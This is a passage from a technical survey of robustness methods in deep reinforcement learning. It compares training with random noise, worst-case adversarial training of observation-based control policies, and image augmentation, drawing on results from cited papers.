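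Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the two-legged Walker2d, where sloppier movement does reduce reward. They trained PPO policies either without disturbances or with disturbances of size 0.2, then tested them at sizes 0, 0.2 and 0.4, averaging over 12 training runs. Each cell gives two returns, the first for ordinary training and the second for training with the disturbance.

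| Disturbance in training and testing | Tested at 0 | Tested at 0.2 | Tested at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise | 3,724 → 3,683 | 2,522 → 3,036 | 938 → 1,304 |
| Action noise | 3,679 → 3,597 | 2,096 → 3,044 | 920 → 1,952 |
| Physics redrawn every step | 3,756 → 3,762 | 3,134 → 3,225 | 2,529 → 2,660 |
| Physics redrawn every episode | 3,725 → 3,418 | 3,229 → 2,985 | 2,462 → 2,468 |

Training with observation noise lowered the clean return by about 1%, far less than the variation between training runs. Randomizing the physics parameters every episode lowered it by about 8%.

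Mild noise during training may even improve performance in noise-free tests. In *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning*, Khraishi and Okhrati (2023) wrote "wrappers", programs that sit between a simulator and a learning algorithm and corrupt sensor readings or rewards or cut episodes short. They trained SAC, TD3 and PPO on five simulated robots for a million steps and tested every policy without noise. For SAC on a humanoid, training with Gaussian noise of 0.001 on the readings raised the return from 4,072 to 5,464. The largest gain, 90% for PPO on Walker2d, came from randomly scaling the reward, not from adding noise to the readings.

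These gains are probably inflated. Khraishi and Okhrati tried 15 wrapper settings at six noise rates and reported the best of the 90 combinations for each task. Each combination had only five or ten training runs, so some would beat ordinary training by luck. The humanoid's returns without noise also varied widely between runs, so one or two failed runs may account for much of the gap.

The harm from strong noise is much clearer. With a standard deviation of 1 at every step, SAC lost 97% of its return on average across the five robots. TD3 lost a third even when the noise affected only 1% of steps. The study ran all its tests without noise, so it measures how much noise training reduces return but not how well it protects a policy against noise.

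Studies on real drones found a similar pattern when the simulated physics was varied during training. In *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025), racing drones earned more reward as the range of variation shrank from 30% to 10%, but with no variation they missed the gates. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) likewise found that too much variation clearly degraded a small drone's control, and it recommends 10% to 20% for properties such as mass and thrust. Some variation helps on real hardware because no simulator matches the machine exactly.

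### When noise prevents learning

Training with noise mostly failed to make policies more robust in Glossop and colleagues' cart-pole experiments. They trained PPO and RAP with white noise of various strengths, then tested each policy across the same range. Policies trained without noise nearly always did best, even in noisy tests. Any observation noise in training brought the score down to almost zero. Policies trained with noise in the physics still did worse than those trained without it, even when training was extended to as many as two million steps.

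This conflicts with Li's results on a similar task. Li searched over four weights and scored each candidate policy on whole episodes, whereas PPO had to train a network from noisy individual steps. The noise scales also differed, so the two studies don't isolate the cause of the conflicting results.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC on three simulated robots with Gaussian noise added to the sensor readings. Even mild noise severely impaired learning on the two harder tasks, a running four-legged robot and a walking humanoid. They attribute this partly to a loss of plasticity, a network's ability to fit new data. SAC's critic also learns partly from its own predictions, so its errors can compound. On the four-legged robot with noise of 0.05, the critic's value estimates grew out of control, and training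 never recovered.

Reinitialising the networks every 200,000 steps helped, and its advantage over ordinary SAC grew with the observation noise. But on the humanoid at the highest noise level, SAC ended up with about the same score with or without reinitialisation. On the easiest task, a two-legged runner, noise helped the networks stay plastic.

Random pushes during training can also prevent learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) reports that they kept a two-legged robot from learning to jump or to stop and stand. A robot that falls before it has made one good jump has no success to learn from.

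Many developers therefore add the noise late. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) first trains a walking policy on perfect readings, then continues with noise, sensor drift and sudden changes of velocity. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Maneuver Control of a Variable-Pitch MAV* (2025) raises the noise gradually as a small aircraft's manoeuvres get harder. Both methods let the policy learn the task before it has to handle bad readings. However, neither paper's description shows how much the schedule itself helped.

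### Noise that differs from the training noise

Some of the benefit usually remains when test noise is stronger than training noise. Zhao and colleagues' walker, trained with observation noise of 0.2, earned 39% more than the ordinary policy when the noise doubled to 0.4, though it kept only about a third of its return without noise. In Li's experiment, training at 0.25 barely helped at a test level of 1, while training at 1 barely reduced performance at 0.25. Overestimating the noise was safer than underestimating it on that easy task, but the learning failures on harder robots are a reason not to simply choose a high level.

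It is harder to predict whether training with noise will help against a different kind of error. Zhao and colleagues found that training with observation noise also made HalfCheetah more robust to action noise and changed physics. On Walker2d, however, even training with changed physics gave no clear benefit when the physics changed. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CrazyFlie 2.X Quadrotor* (2023), training a drone against sustained, wind-like pushes made no significant difference to how well it withstood them, because the policy trained without them already coped.

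A recent experiment with a robot hand shows the contrast between fresh and fixed errors especially clearly. In *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained policies to fit a cap on a bottle or a plunger into a syringe using the fingers of a single hand. During training, they added fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre to the estimated positions of the parts. In simulated tests, performance stayed above 60% with noise of up to 3 centimetres. Adding a constant offset to the noise did more damage. On the syringe task, large offsets made the policy perform worse than one that received no object positions and relied on its finger joints. Camera misalignment produces this kind of offset, so a developer who tests only with fresh noise could miss a likely failure.

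Developers can also train policies with fixed errors. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing* (2025) added both a constant bias and fresh noise to a four-legged robot's terrain readings. The policy earned slightly more reward in training than one trained without the bias.

### Does memory help more than noise training?

Memory may be an alternative to noise training, since it lets a policy check a reading against earlier ones. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, Rodić (2025) compared the two by training four versions of PPO: plain, recurrent (with an LSTM), noise-trained, and recurrent with noise training. Each version trained for 100,000 steps in five separate runs on a cart-pole and a highway-driving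 simulator. The tests added Gaussian noise with standard deviations from 0 to 0.5, with 100 episodes at each level.

On the cart-pole, plain PPO fell from nearly 500 points without noise to about 160 at the strongest noise. The recurrent version scored roughly 270 points without noise (229 fewer than plain PPO) and 290 at the strongest noise (132 more). It had the best robustness score of the four, but that score measures the share of clean performance a policy keeps, so a low clean score raises it. The recurrent policy reached only 270 of 500 points on clean readings, so it had not learned the task well, and longer training might change the comparison.

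The driving results favour noise training. At the strongest noise, plain PPO scored about 10, recurrent PPO about 14, and noise-trained PPO about 18 with or without recurrence. But the thesis is weak evidence for a general ranking. It describes the recurrent version as the most robust on the cart-pole in its results section, and the noise-trained version as the most robust in its conclusion. It also gives the training noise as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, and its reported significance tests compare only the recurrent and plain versions.

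On more complicated robots, memory seems to matter most when the policy also trains with noise. The four-legged robot with biased terrain readings performed inconsistently when its developers removed either its history of observations or a separate network that estimated its state. Pei and colleagues trained two networks with noise and found that an LSTM learned better from the same amount of practice than a network that received the last eight steps as one long input. By contrast, the LSTM policies in the previous section trained on clean readings and gained little protection from their memory.

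The memory can also sit outside the policy. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026), on controlling simulated fluid flow, puts a fixed filter in front of a trained controller. At each step, the filter predicts the next sensor values from its previous estimate and the last action, then moves that prediction a tenth of the way towards the new measurement. Without retraining, the filtered controller reached an average cost of 74.9, compared with 71.9 for a controller trained with TD3. The uncertainty range for the difference stayed within the 10% margin the researchers had set beforehand as acceptable.

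Such a filter has the same weakness as training only on noise drawn afresh at each step. When the true value is constant, moving the estimate a tenth of the way toward each new reading reduces that noise to about 23% of its original size but leaves a constant offset unchanged.

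## Does training against worst-case perturbations work better than random noise?

Worst-case training probably works better than random noise against errors chosen to do harm. It either trains the policy on the most damaging observation errors within a set size or restricts how much those errors can change its actions. On most simulated robots, the best versions preserve far more return under attack than ordinary training does. The comparison with noise training is indirect, because the main experiments leave out policies trained only on random noise. Worst-case training also tends to lower performance when observations are free of errors, and its measured benefit depends on how hard the experimenters searched for harmful errors.

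### Why random noise misses the harmful errors

When errors are small, each reading contributes its error multiplied by the network's sensitivity to that reading, and the output changes by roughly the sum of these contributions. An adversary can choose the sign of every error so that all the contributions push the same way. Random contributions have mixed signs and mostly cancel. If the output is equally sensitive to all n readings and the random errors are uniform within a maximum-norm budget, then

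$$\frac{\text{worst-case change}}{\text{typical random change}} = \sqrt{3n}$$

This ratio is about 6 for Hopper (11 readings), 18 for Ant (111 readings) and 34 for Humanoid, a simulated robot with arms and legs (376 readings). It is smaller if a few readings dominate.

Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinary PPO policy on Humanoid with observation errors of up to 0.075. It scored 5,271 without errors and 5,648 with uniform random errors, but only 884 under the strongest of five attacks. Training with random noise at this level would rarely expose the policy to an error that makes it fall, so it would learn little about withstanding one.

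### A remedy from image recognition

In adversarial training, an existing method for image classifiers, researchers alter each training image so that the classifier gets it wrong, then train on the altered image with the original label. Zhang and colleagues tried the same idea with PPO, altering the observations in half or all of the training steps. None of the policies learned its task. In tests without perturbations, the Hopper policy scored 174 after training with half the steps altered and 6 with all of them altered, compared with 3,167 after ordinary training.

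Results on video games were also poor. On Pong, altering half the training frames lowered DQN's score on unaltered frames from a perfect 21 to 10. An attack that changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range still reduced the score to −21, the lowest possible.

One likely reason is that a policy influences its own training data. Altering an observation can change the policy's action, and therefore the states it visits next. For example, a robot that falls within a few steps gains little experience of anything else. In image classification, by contrast, slightly altering a training image leaves its label and the other images unchanged.

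The attacks used in training were also weak. They searched for observations to which PPO's critic assigns a low value, but this critic estimates the value of states, not actions, so such an observation need not cause a bad action. A policy trained against weak attacks can learn the task and still be vulnerable to stronger ones. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, similar adversarial training produced a HalfCheetah policy with a return of 5,241 without an attack and 447 under the strongest attack.

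### Penalties on harmful changes

Regularisation methods keep the training observations clean and add a penalty to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{robust}}$$

L_RL is the learning algorithm's usual loss, and the weight λ sets how much robustness counts. Three versions recur in the experiments.

**SA-Reg**, the state-adversarial regulariser of Zhang and colleagues, penalises the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that any observation within the budget can cause. For continuous actions, PPO's policy outputs a mean μ and draws the action from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With one action, the penalty in state s is

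$$\max_{\lVert \hat{s}-s\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \frac{\big(\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If σ is 0.5 and the worst observation moves the mean torque from 0.2 to 0.5, the penalty is 0.18. Doubling the movement quadruples the penalty. For DQN, the penalty applies when a false observation could bring another action's Q-value close to or above that of the preferred action.

Training can either search for the worst observation or calculate a bound on its effect. Convex relaxation calculates a bound by replacing each nonlinear function in the network with linear upper and lower bounds. This gives a range that contains the network's output for every observation within the perturbation budget. The range may be wider than necessary, in which case the training penalty overstates the worst-case effect.

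Like the bound on lost return that motivates it, SA-Reg does not distinguish harmful changes of action from harmless ones.

**RADIAL**, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2021, distinguishes good actions from bad ones. It calculates the range of probabilities each action could have within the budget, then computes PPO's loss as if every better-than-average action had its lowest possible probability and every worse-than-average action its highest. If the lander should fire its main engine, and false readings could put the probability of that action between 0.55 and 0.80, RADIAL uses 0.55. RADIAL relies on accurate estimates of which actions are better than average, and it treats each step separately.

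**WocaR-RL**, short for worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning, looks further ahead. Liang and colleagues published it in 2022. An extra network estimates the return that follows an action if an adversary chooses all later observations:

$$Q_{\text{wc}}(s,a) = r + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} Q_{\text{wc}}(s',a')$$

Here s′ is the next state, and A_adv(s′) is the set of actions that a false observation within the budget could make the policy take in that state. Training then favours actions with a high worst-case value. How well the method works depends on how accurately the extra network estimates these values.

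### Training alongside an adversary

Penalizing changes in action does not stop a policy from planning a risky route, like the one beside the trap in the gridworld. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) give the example of choosing between a short, narrow bridge and a longer, wider one. The wider bridge may be better in fog, but a policy can learn this only if training accounts for the consequences of later errors.

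ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) does so by training two networks in turn. The adversary first trains against the current policy, as in the learned attacks described earlier. The policy then trains while the adversary alters its observations, and the cycle repeats. This requires a second network and more simulator training. It also depends on the adversary learning well enough to expose the policy's weaknesses.

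*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* trained 21 policies for each combination of method and robot and reported the one with median robustness. Each cell below gives the clean return, then the lowest return across six types of attack.

| Robot | SA-Reg | ATLA | ATLA with LSTM | ATLA with LSTM and SA-Reg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 → 1,076 | 2,559 → 976 | 3,487 → 1,224 | 3,291 → 1,772 |
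| Walker2d | 4,487 → 2,908 | 3,138 → 2,213 | 3,920 → 3,219 | 3,842 → 3,239 |
| Ant | 4,292 → 2,511 | 4,894 → 33 | 5,612 → 716 | 5,359 → 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 → 3,028 | 5,417 → 2,170 | 5,766 → 2,485 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

Without memory, ATLA did worse under attack than SA-Reg on all four robots. Adding memory with an LSTM helped on each robot, probably because ATLA trains the LSTM on false readings, which clean training does not. The result on Ant was still poor without SA-Reg, possibly because the adversary has to learn which errors to add to 111 readings at once.

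A variant called PA-ATLA reduces the number of values the adversary has to choose. The adversary chooses a bad action for the policy, and a separate calculation finds a false observation that pushes the policy towards it. In Ant, the adversary therefore chooses eight action values instead of 111 observation errors.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, timed these methods on HalfCheetah:

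| Method | Extra practice in the simulator | Extra network | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | No | No | 1.18 |
| SA-Reg | No | No | 2.19 |
| RADIAL | No | No | 2.40 |
| WocaR-RL | No | Yes | 2.49 |
| ATLA | Yes | Yes | 2.53 |
| PA-ATLA | Yes | Yes | 4.57 |

They trained every method for 2 million steps, which may be too few for ATLA. Nakanishi and colleagues trained ATLA for 10 million steps on the same robot, twice as many as they used for ordinary PPO.

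### Networks with limited sensitivity

A designer can also build the network so that observation errors have a limited effect on its output. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) does this with SortRL, whose network scores each action so that no score can change by more than the largest change in any reading. Each unit sorts the sizes of its inputs and takes a weighted sum of them, with fixed weights that add up to at most 1, so no layer can enlarge an error.

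An error of size ε can lower the best action's score and raise another action's score by at most ε each, so the chosen action cannot change while the error is smaller than half the gap between the two highest scores. If the two highest scores are 1.30 for the main engine and 1.10 for the left engine, errors below 0.10 cannot change the lander's choice.

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not train this network well, because the range of observations keeps shifting as the policy improves. Nie and colleagues first train an ordinary network as a teacher, then train the SortRL network to copy its actions and widen the gaps between scores. The method works only for a fixed list of actions. The SortRL network also learns the teacher's routes, including any that leave little room for error.

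### Testing against thousands of attackers

The broadest comparison comes from Andam and colleagues, who tested eight training methods on three simulated robots. They used 2,328 attackers for each method and robot:

- 432 learned the value of the policy's actions, then searched for readings that lead to low-value ones.
- 600 learned harmful readings directly by trial and error.
- 1,296 learned which wrong actions do the most damage, then searched for readings that cause them.

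Each attacker ran for 1,000 episodes, and the attacks together took about 33,000 processor-hours. The table gives the clean return, then the lowest return that any type of attack produced. Both are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the results. The three RaC methods adjust the penalty weight during training.

| Method | HalfCheetah (ε = 0.15) | Hopper (ε = 0.075) | Walker2d (ε = 0.05) |
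|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| RADIAL with SA-Reg | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |
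| RaC-Mono | 5,335 → 4,670 | 2,782 → 1,157 | 4,434 → 1,603 |

Adding SA-Reg improved both RADIAL and WocaR-RL on every robot. The largest gain was on HalfCheetah, where WocaR-RL alone fell from 5,666 to −89 but kept 4,397 with SA-Reg. Andam and colleagues explain in the importance-sampling paper that the original WocaR-RL already includes a weighted form of SA-Reg, which they left out to test each component separately. The HalfCheetah result therefore doesn't show that the original method fails.

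SA-Reg is not enough by itself, though. On Walker2d, its return fell from 6,129 to 401, while combinations with RADIAL or WocaR-RL kept returns of around 4,000 or more. On Hopper, every method remained vulnerable, and even the best, RaC-Radial, lost 43% of its clean return.

Many of the smaller differences in the table mean little. On Walker2d, RaC-Radial has the highest worst-case average, but its returns under the three types of attack had standard deviations of 1,333 to 2,002. The range for WocaR-RL with SA-Reg was 149 to 842, so it may better suit a user who cares about the worst runs, even though its average is 200 points lower. Andam and colleagues tried many training settings and reported the policy that did best under attack. The table therefore shows what each method can achieve after careful tuning, and a typical training run may do much worse.

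### Setting the penalty weight automatically

The weight λ is hard to choose. If it is too small, the policy stays fragile, and if it is too large, the policy may barely do the task. The usual approach is to train many policies with different weights and keep the best. Andam and colleagues instead treat robustness as a constraint, hence the name RaC. For RaC-SA and RaC-Radial, they set the largest acceptable loss as a share η of the current policy's return. The training program then repeats four steps:

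1. It collects episodes with the current policy.
2. It estimates an upper bound C on the return that the worst observations could cost.
3. It compares C with the limit, Δ = η × |current return|.
4. It updates the policy and adjusts the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \nu\,(C-\Delta)\big)$$

Suppose the discounted return is 300 and η is 20%, so Δ is 60. If C is 90, the weight rises by 30ν, where ν is a small step size. If C later falls to 50, the weight drops by 10ν. RaC-SA calculates C from the bound described earlier, and RaC-Radial uses a similar bound that includes RADIAL's loss. RaC-Mono instead requires that worst-case return not fall from one update to the next.

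The tolerance η does not reliably predict the actual loss. In the table, the RaC-SA policy for HalfCheetah used a tolerance of 50% and lost 4%, while the one for Walker2d used 10% and lost 33%. To make the method practical, Andam and colleagues estimate the largest reward from recent episodes and leave out part of the bound, which weakens the guarantee.

The user must still choose the tolerance η, and setting it too strictly can lower performance under attack. Against the value-based attackers on HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial scored 4,680 with η at 20% but only 888 at 10%. A tolerance of 20% gave the most consistent results across the three robots. RaC-SA took only about 19 minutes longer to train than SA-Reg.

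### How hard did the testers look?

A high return under attack may mean that the policy is robust, or that the attackers were poorly tuned. In tests by Nakanishi and colleagues, a Walker2d policy trained with PPO and SA-Reg earned a return of 4,323 without errors. Attackers trained with PPO did not reduce its return below 3,967. Attackers trained with SAC reduced it to 293 and 281 in two attacks of the same types and within the same budget.

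Andam and colleagues trained attackers with 432 combinations of settings against each of six defences. The strongest 5% of combinations against one defence had little overlap with the strongest 5% against another. A researcher who tunes an attacker against an old method and reuses those settings on a new one could therefore overestimate the new method's robustness.

A policy may withstand most attackers but fail against a few. If 1% of attacker settings succeed, a test of 30 random settings would miss every successful one 74% of the time, and a test of 200 would do so 13% of the time. Earlier studies typically used about 30 to 200 settings. Even testing 2,328 attackers cannot prove that no stronger one exists.

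Averaging over attackers can also hide these failures. On Walker2d, SA-Reg did better than the new importance-sampling method when Andam and colleagues averaged returns over more than the worst 2% of attackers, but worse when they counted only the most damaging ones. The better policy could therefore depend on whether an engineer expects ordinary faults or must limit the worst case.

### Two ways to reuse training data

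The importance-sampling method, called Advis, estimates worst-case return from episodes that PPO has already collected. For each recorded action, it calculates how much more or less likely that action would have been under harmful observations. It multiplies these ratios along the episode and weights the episode's return by the product. Training then raises the estimated worst-case return or narrows its gap to the clean return. The estimate accounts for effects over several steps without requiring an extra network or more episodes.

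Because the ratios compound, a few episodes could dominate the estimate. A ratio of 0.9 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of about 0.00003, while a ratio of 1.1 gives nearly 14,000. To limit this effect, Andam and colleagues use short stretches of each episode and increase the error budget gradually.

Advis kept 4,111 of its clean return of 4,781 on HalfCheetah, 1,569 of 2,600 on Hopper and 2,155 of 4,627 on Walker2d. It outperformed SA-Reg, RADIAL, WocaR-RL and both forms of ATLA, each tested without added penalties. It also trained faster than the other defences, taking 1.67 hours on HalfCheetah with a similar batch size. However, the combinations in the larger table were stronger on HalfCheetah and much stronger on Walker2d. The results for SA-Reg, RADIAL and WocaR-RL are identical in the two papers, so the second paper does not independently confirm the first.

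Nakanishi and colleagues reduce the amount of experience needed for training by using SAC, an off-policy algorithm that can learn from experience collected by earlier versions of the policy. Their method, VALT, uses SAC's estimates of action values to find observations that would lead to low-value actions, and trains the policy to cope with them, so it doesn't need a separately trained opponent.

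On HalfCheetah, one version of VALT scored 4,647 under the strongest attack after 1 million training steps, while ATLA with SA-Reg scored 3,504 after 10 million. But SAC with SA-Reg was more robust than VALT on Walker2d, and so was PPO with SA-Reg on Ant. On Hopper, ordinary SAC scored 3,199 without an attack and 2,979 under attack, so a defence could add little.

### The price of worst-case protection

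This protection can reduce performance when there are no errors. In the same experiments, ordinary SAC scored 10,985 on HalfCheetah without errors, while the more robust VALT policy scored 6,027, or 45% less. A larger penalty does not necessarily provide more protection. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, the largest SA-Reg weight lowered Hopper's clean return to 1,436, and the policy was still less robust than those trained with ATLA.

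Whether it is worth giving up clean reward for worst-case reward depends partly on how often harmful errors occur. On Walker2d, WocaR-RL alone scored a reward of 6,403 in clean episodes and 185 in the worst case, compared with 4,800 and 4,444 when SA-Reg was added. If every episode were either clean or worst-case, adding SA-Reg would raise the average reward only if more than about 27% of episodes were worst-case. If a single fall would destroy the robot, SA-Reg could be worthwhile even if worst-case episodes were much rarer.

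Worst-case training can help or hurt under ordinary sensor noise. With uniform random errors within the same budget, SA-Reg raised the return from 2,101 to 2,710 on Hopper and from 3,007 to 4,867 on Walker2d. It lowered the return from 5,261 to 4,986 on Ant and from 5,486 to 3,619 on HalfCheetah, where the training had already removed much of the performance without noise.

On some tasks, this training causes almost no loss of performance when there is no attack. On Humanoid, Zhang and colleagues found that SA-Reg raised the clean return from 5,271 to 6,624, and the return was still 6,074 under the strongest attack. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) trained four simulated robots to reach their goals on a small grid. The strongest attack cut the ordinary policy's success rate from 95.8% to 2.5%. After training with SA-Reg and altered observations,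 the rate was 96.7% without an attack and 59.2% under the strongest one.

Ahmed generated the altered observations by attacking a fixed, previously trained policy. In early trials, the attacks targeted the policy being trained, which soon chose almost the same action every time and stopped exploring. He also introduced the SA-Reg penalty only after the robots had begun to learn the task, much as developers of walking robots delay adding sensor noise.

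Random noise was a useful addition to this training. Ahmed fine-tuned the policy with a penalty that encourages it to keep its preferred action when Gaussian noise alters the observation. Success rose to 77.5% under the strongest attack and was 95.0% on clean observations. The average gain across all 21 attack settings was only 2.4 percentage points, so most of the benefit came in the hardest cases.

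## Does image augmentation in training carry over to unseen scenes?

New wallpaper behind a robot can change thousands of pixels by far more than the error budgets in the previous section, but the robot should act exactly as before. Image augmentation prepares a policy for such changes by altering the pictures it trains on. The benefit carries over mainly to unseen scenes that differ from the training scenes in the same way the altered pictures did. Applying augmentation in the wrong part of the learning algorithm can stop a policy from learning at all.

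### Common alterations and what they assume

Five alterations account for most of the experiments.

| Alteration | What the program does | Real change it resembles | When it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | Cuts out a random patch, such as 84 × 84 pixels from a frame of 100 × 100 | A slightly moved camera | The patch leaves out something important |
| Shift | Moves the whole picture a few pixels and fills in the edge | A slightly moved camera | The policy has to output absolute positions |
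| Colour change | Randomly changes hue, saturation and brightness | New paint or lighting | Colour identifies the target |
| Random convolution | Passes the picture through a filter with random weights, which changes colours and textures but keeps most outlines | New materials | Colour or texture identifies the target |
| Overlay | Blends the picture with an unrelated photograph | A cluttered or moving background | The photograph hides a small object |

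If the policy receives several frames at once, as in the Atari experiments, the program has to alter them all in the same way, because otherwise a random shift would look like movement.

All of these alterations rest on the assumption that the right action stays the same. Hansen, Su and Wang, in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, write it as

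$$Q(s,a) = Q(\tau(s,\nu),a)$$

for every state s and action a. Here τ is the alteration and ν is its random setting, such as the number of pixels to shift. If every action has the same Q-value before and after the alteration, the best action is the same too.

Mirroring breaks this assumption. Suppose a camera-guided lander is to the left of its pad and has to steer right. In the mirrored picture it is to the right of the pad, so training on that picture with the original action teaches the policy to steer away. This conflicts with examples from ordinary flight, where almost the same picture appears when the craft really is on the right and has to steer left. Swapping the left and right engines in the recorded action would fix the problem, as long as the physics is symmetrical.

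Whether an image alteration is safe can depend on how the policy expresses its actions. Shifting the image moves a robot's gripper and the cup beside it by the same amount, so "move 3 centimetres left" is still correct. A policy that outputs the cup's coordinates on the table would need to output different ones. Rotating the image 90 degrees changes the correct button in a game where the buttons mean up, down, left and right, but it does not change the torque that a walking robot's knee needs.

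### Gains on new game levels

Procgen, a benchmark from OpenAI, consists of 16 simple video games whose levels are generated by a program. Researchers usually train a policy on 200 levels of a game and test it on new levels, which differ in appearance and layout.

*Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* introduced RAD, the simplest approach, which alters the training images and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. The table shows average scores on unseen levels for PPO policies trained on 200 levels, with three training runs per setting.

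| Alteration in training | BigFish | StarPilot | Jumper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 6.0 |
| Crop | 6.7 | 24.3 | 5.2 |
| Small black patch | 3.3 | 24.5 | 5.4 |
| Colour change | 1.5 | 20.6 | 5.9 |
| Rotation by quarter turns | 1.5 | 15.7 | 5.5 |
| Random convolution | 1.2 | 11.0 | 5.2 |

Cropping raised the BigFish score by more than half, but random convolution cut it by almost three quarters. Training on 100 levels with cropping gave a higher BigFish score (5.4) than training on 200 levels without it. None of the augmentations helped on Jumper, where the policy has to find its way through unfamiliar maps, because altering images of old maps does not produce new ones.

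The ranking of augmentations changed when only the levels' appearance was new. In a modified version of CoinRun, a related game, the policy trained on levels with half of the visual themes and was tested on the other half. Random convolution and colour changes helped more than cropping.

Augmentation can help a policy learn the task itself, so a higher score on new levels does not necessarily mean that the policy handles unfamiliar scenes better. On a simulated walking task, SAC scored 42 out of 1,000 when trained on unaltered images and 918 when trained with random crops, with both scores measured in the training scene.

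### Why careless augmentation breaks learning

A reinforcement-learning algorithm calculates its training signal partly from its own networks' outputs, so altering an image can also alter the signal, whereas an image classifier learns from fixed labels.

With PPO, the trouble comes from comparing two policies. PPO records each action along with the probability that the old policy gave it, then divides the updated policy's probability by the recorded one. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that RAD puts an altered picture f(s) into only one half of this ratio:

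$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid f(s))}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

Before the first update, the two policies are identical, so the ratio should be 1. But if a policy moves left with probability 0.8 on the clean picture and 0.2 on a recoloured copy, the ratio is 0.25, as if the policy had already changed drastically. PPO then gives the example a quarter of its proper weight if moving left was a good action, and the clipping rule discards it if moving left was a bad one. If the two probabilities are swapped, the ratio is 4, so PPO discards good actions and gives bad ones four times their proper weight.

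In algorithms that learn Q-values, such as DQN and SAC, the noise enters through the learning target. In simplified form, the target for an action is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$q_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{target}}(s_{t+1}, a')$$

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the network values the next picture at 50 when it is clean, 40 when it is recoloured and 60 when it is shifted. The same experience then produces a target of 50.5, 40.6 or 60.4, depending on which version is drawn at random. Such errors can compound, as they did when SAC trained on noisy sensor readings. Hansen and colleagues describe another problem, over-regularisation, in which altered pictures dominate the updates and the network's estimates get worse even for clean pictures.

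### Three remedies

Later methods differ mainly in which calculations use the augmented image. In this table, "actor" refers to the policy network, which trains alongside the critic.

| Method | Actor's update | Critic's estimate | Learning target |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD (with SAC) | Altered | Altered | Altered |
| DrAC (with PPO) | Clean, plus a penalty | Clean, plus a penalty | Clean |
| SVEA (with SAC) | Clean | Clean and altered | Clean |
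| SADA (with SAC) | Clean and altered | Clean and altered | Clean |

**DrAC**, the method of Raileanu and colleagues, calculates PPO's usual objective from clean pictures and subtracts two penalties:

$$J_{\text{DrAC}} = J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha\,(G_\pi + G_V)$$

G_π measures how far the action probabilities on the altered picture are from those on the clean one. G_V is the squared difference between the critic's estimates for the two pictures, and α sets the weight of both penalties. DrAC resembles SA-Reg from the previous section, but it applies a large random alteration instead of searching for the most harmful small error.

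Raileanu and colleagues tested DrAC on unseen levels of all 16 Procgen games, with ten training runs per game. With ordinary PPO's score set to 100, RAD averaged 131 and DrAC 138, each using the best of eight alterations for each game. That difference is smaller than the variation they report, about 10 points for each method. DrAC's penalties mattered most with harsh alterations. On three games where greyscale conversion or random convolution made RAD much worse than ordinary PPO, DrAC did about as well as PPO or better.

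Choosing the best alteration after seeing the results could make a method look better than it is, but a version of DrAC that chose during training, using only its recent training scores, averaged 140. Choosing at random before each update lowered the average to 103, barely above ordinary PPO. The right alteration is hard to guess in advance. The games Ninja and Jumper look similar, but colour changes worked best on one and random convolution on the other.

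The most direct test of whether the policies learned to ignore appearance was to change the background of training levels. The average divergence between a policy's action probabilities before and after the change was 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for the version of DrAC that selects its own augmentation. Augmentation therefore reduced the effect of an irrelevant background by about a quarter with RAD and a third with DrAC.

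**SVEA**, the method of Hansen and colleagues, always calculates the target q from the clean next picture. The critic then learns to predict that target from both versions of the current picture:

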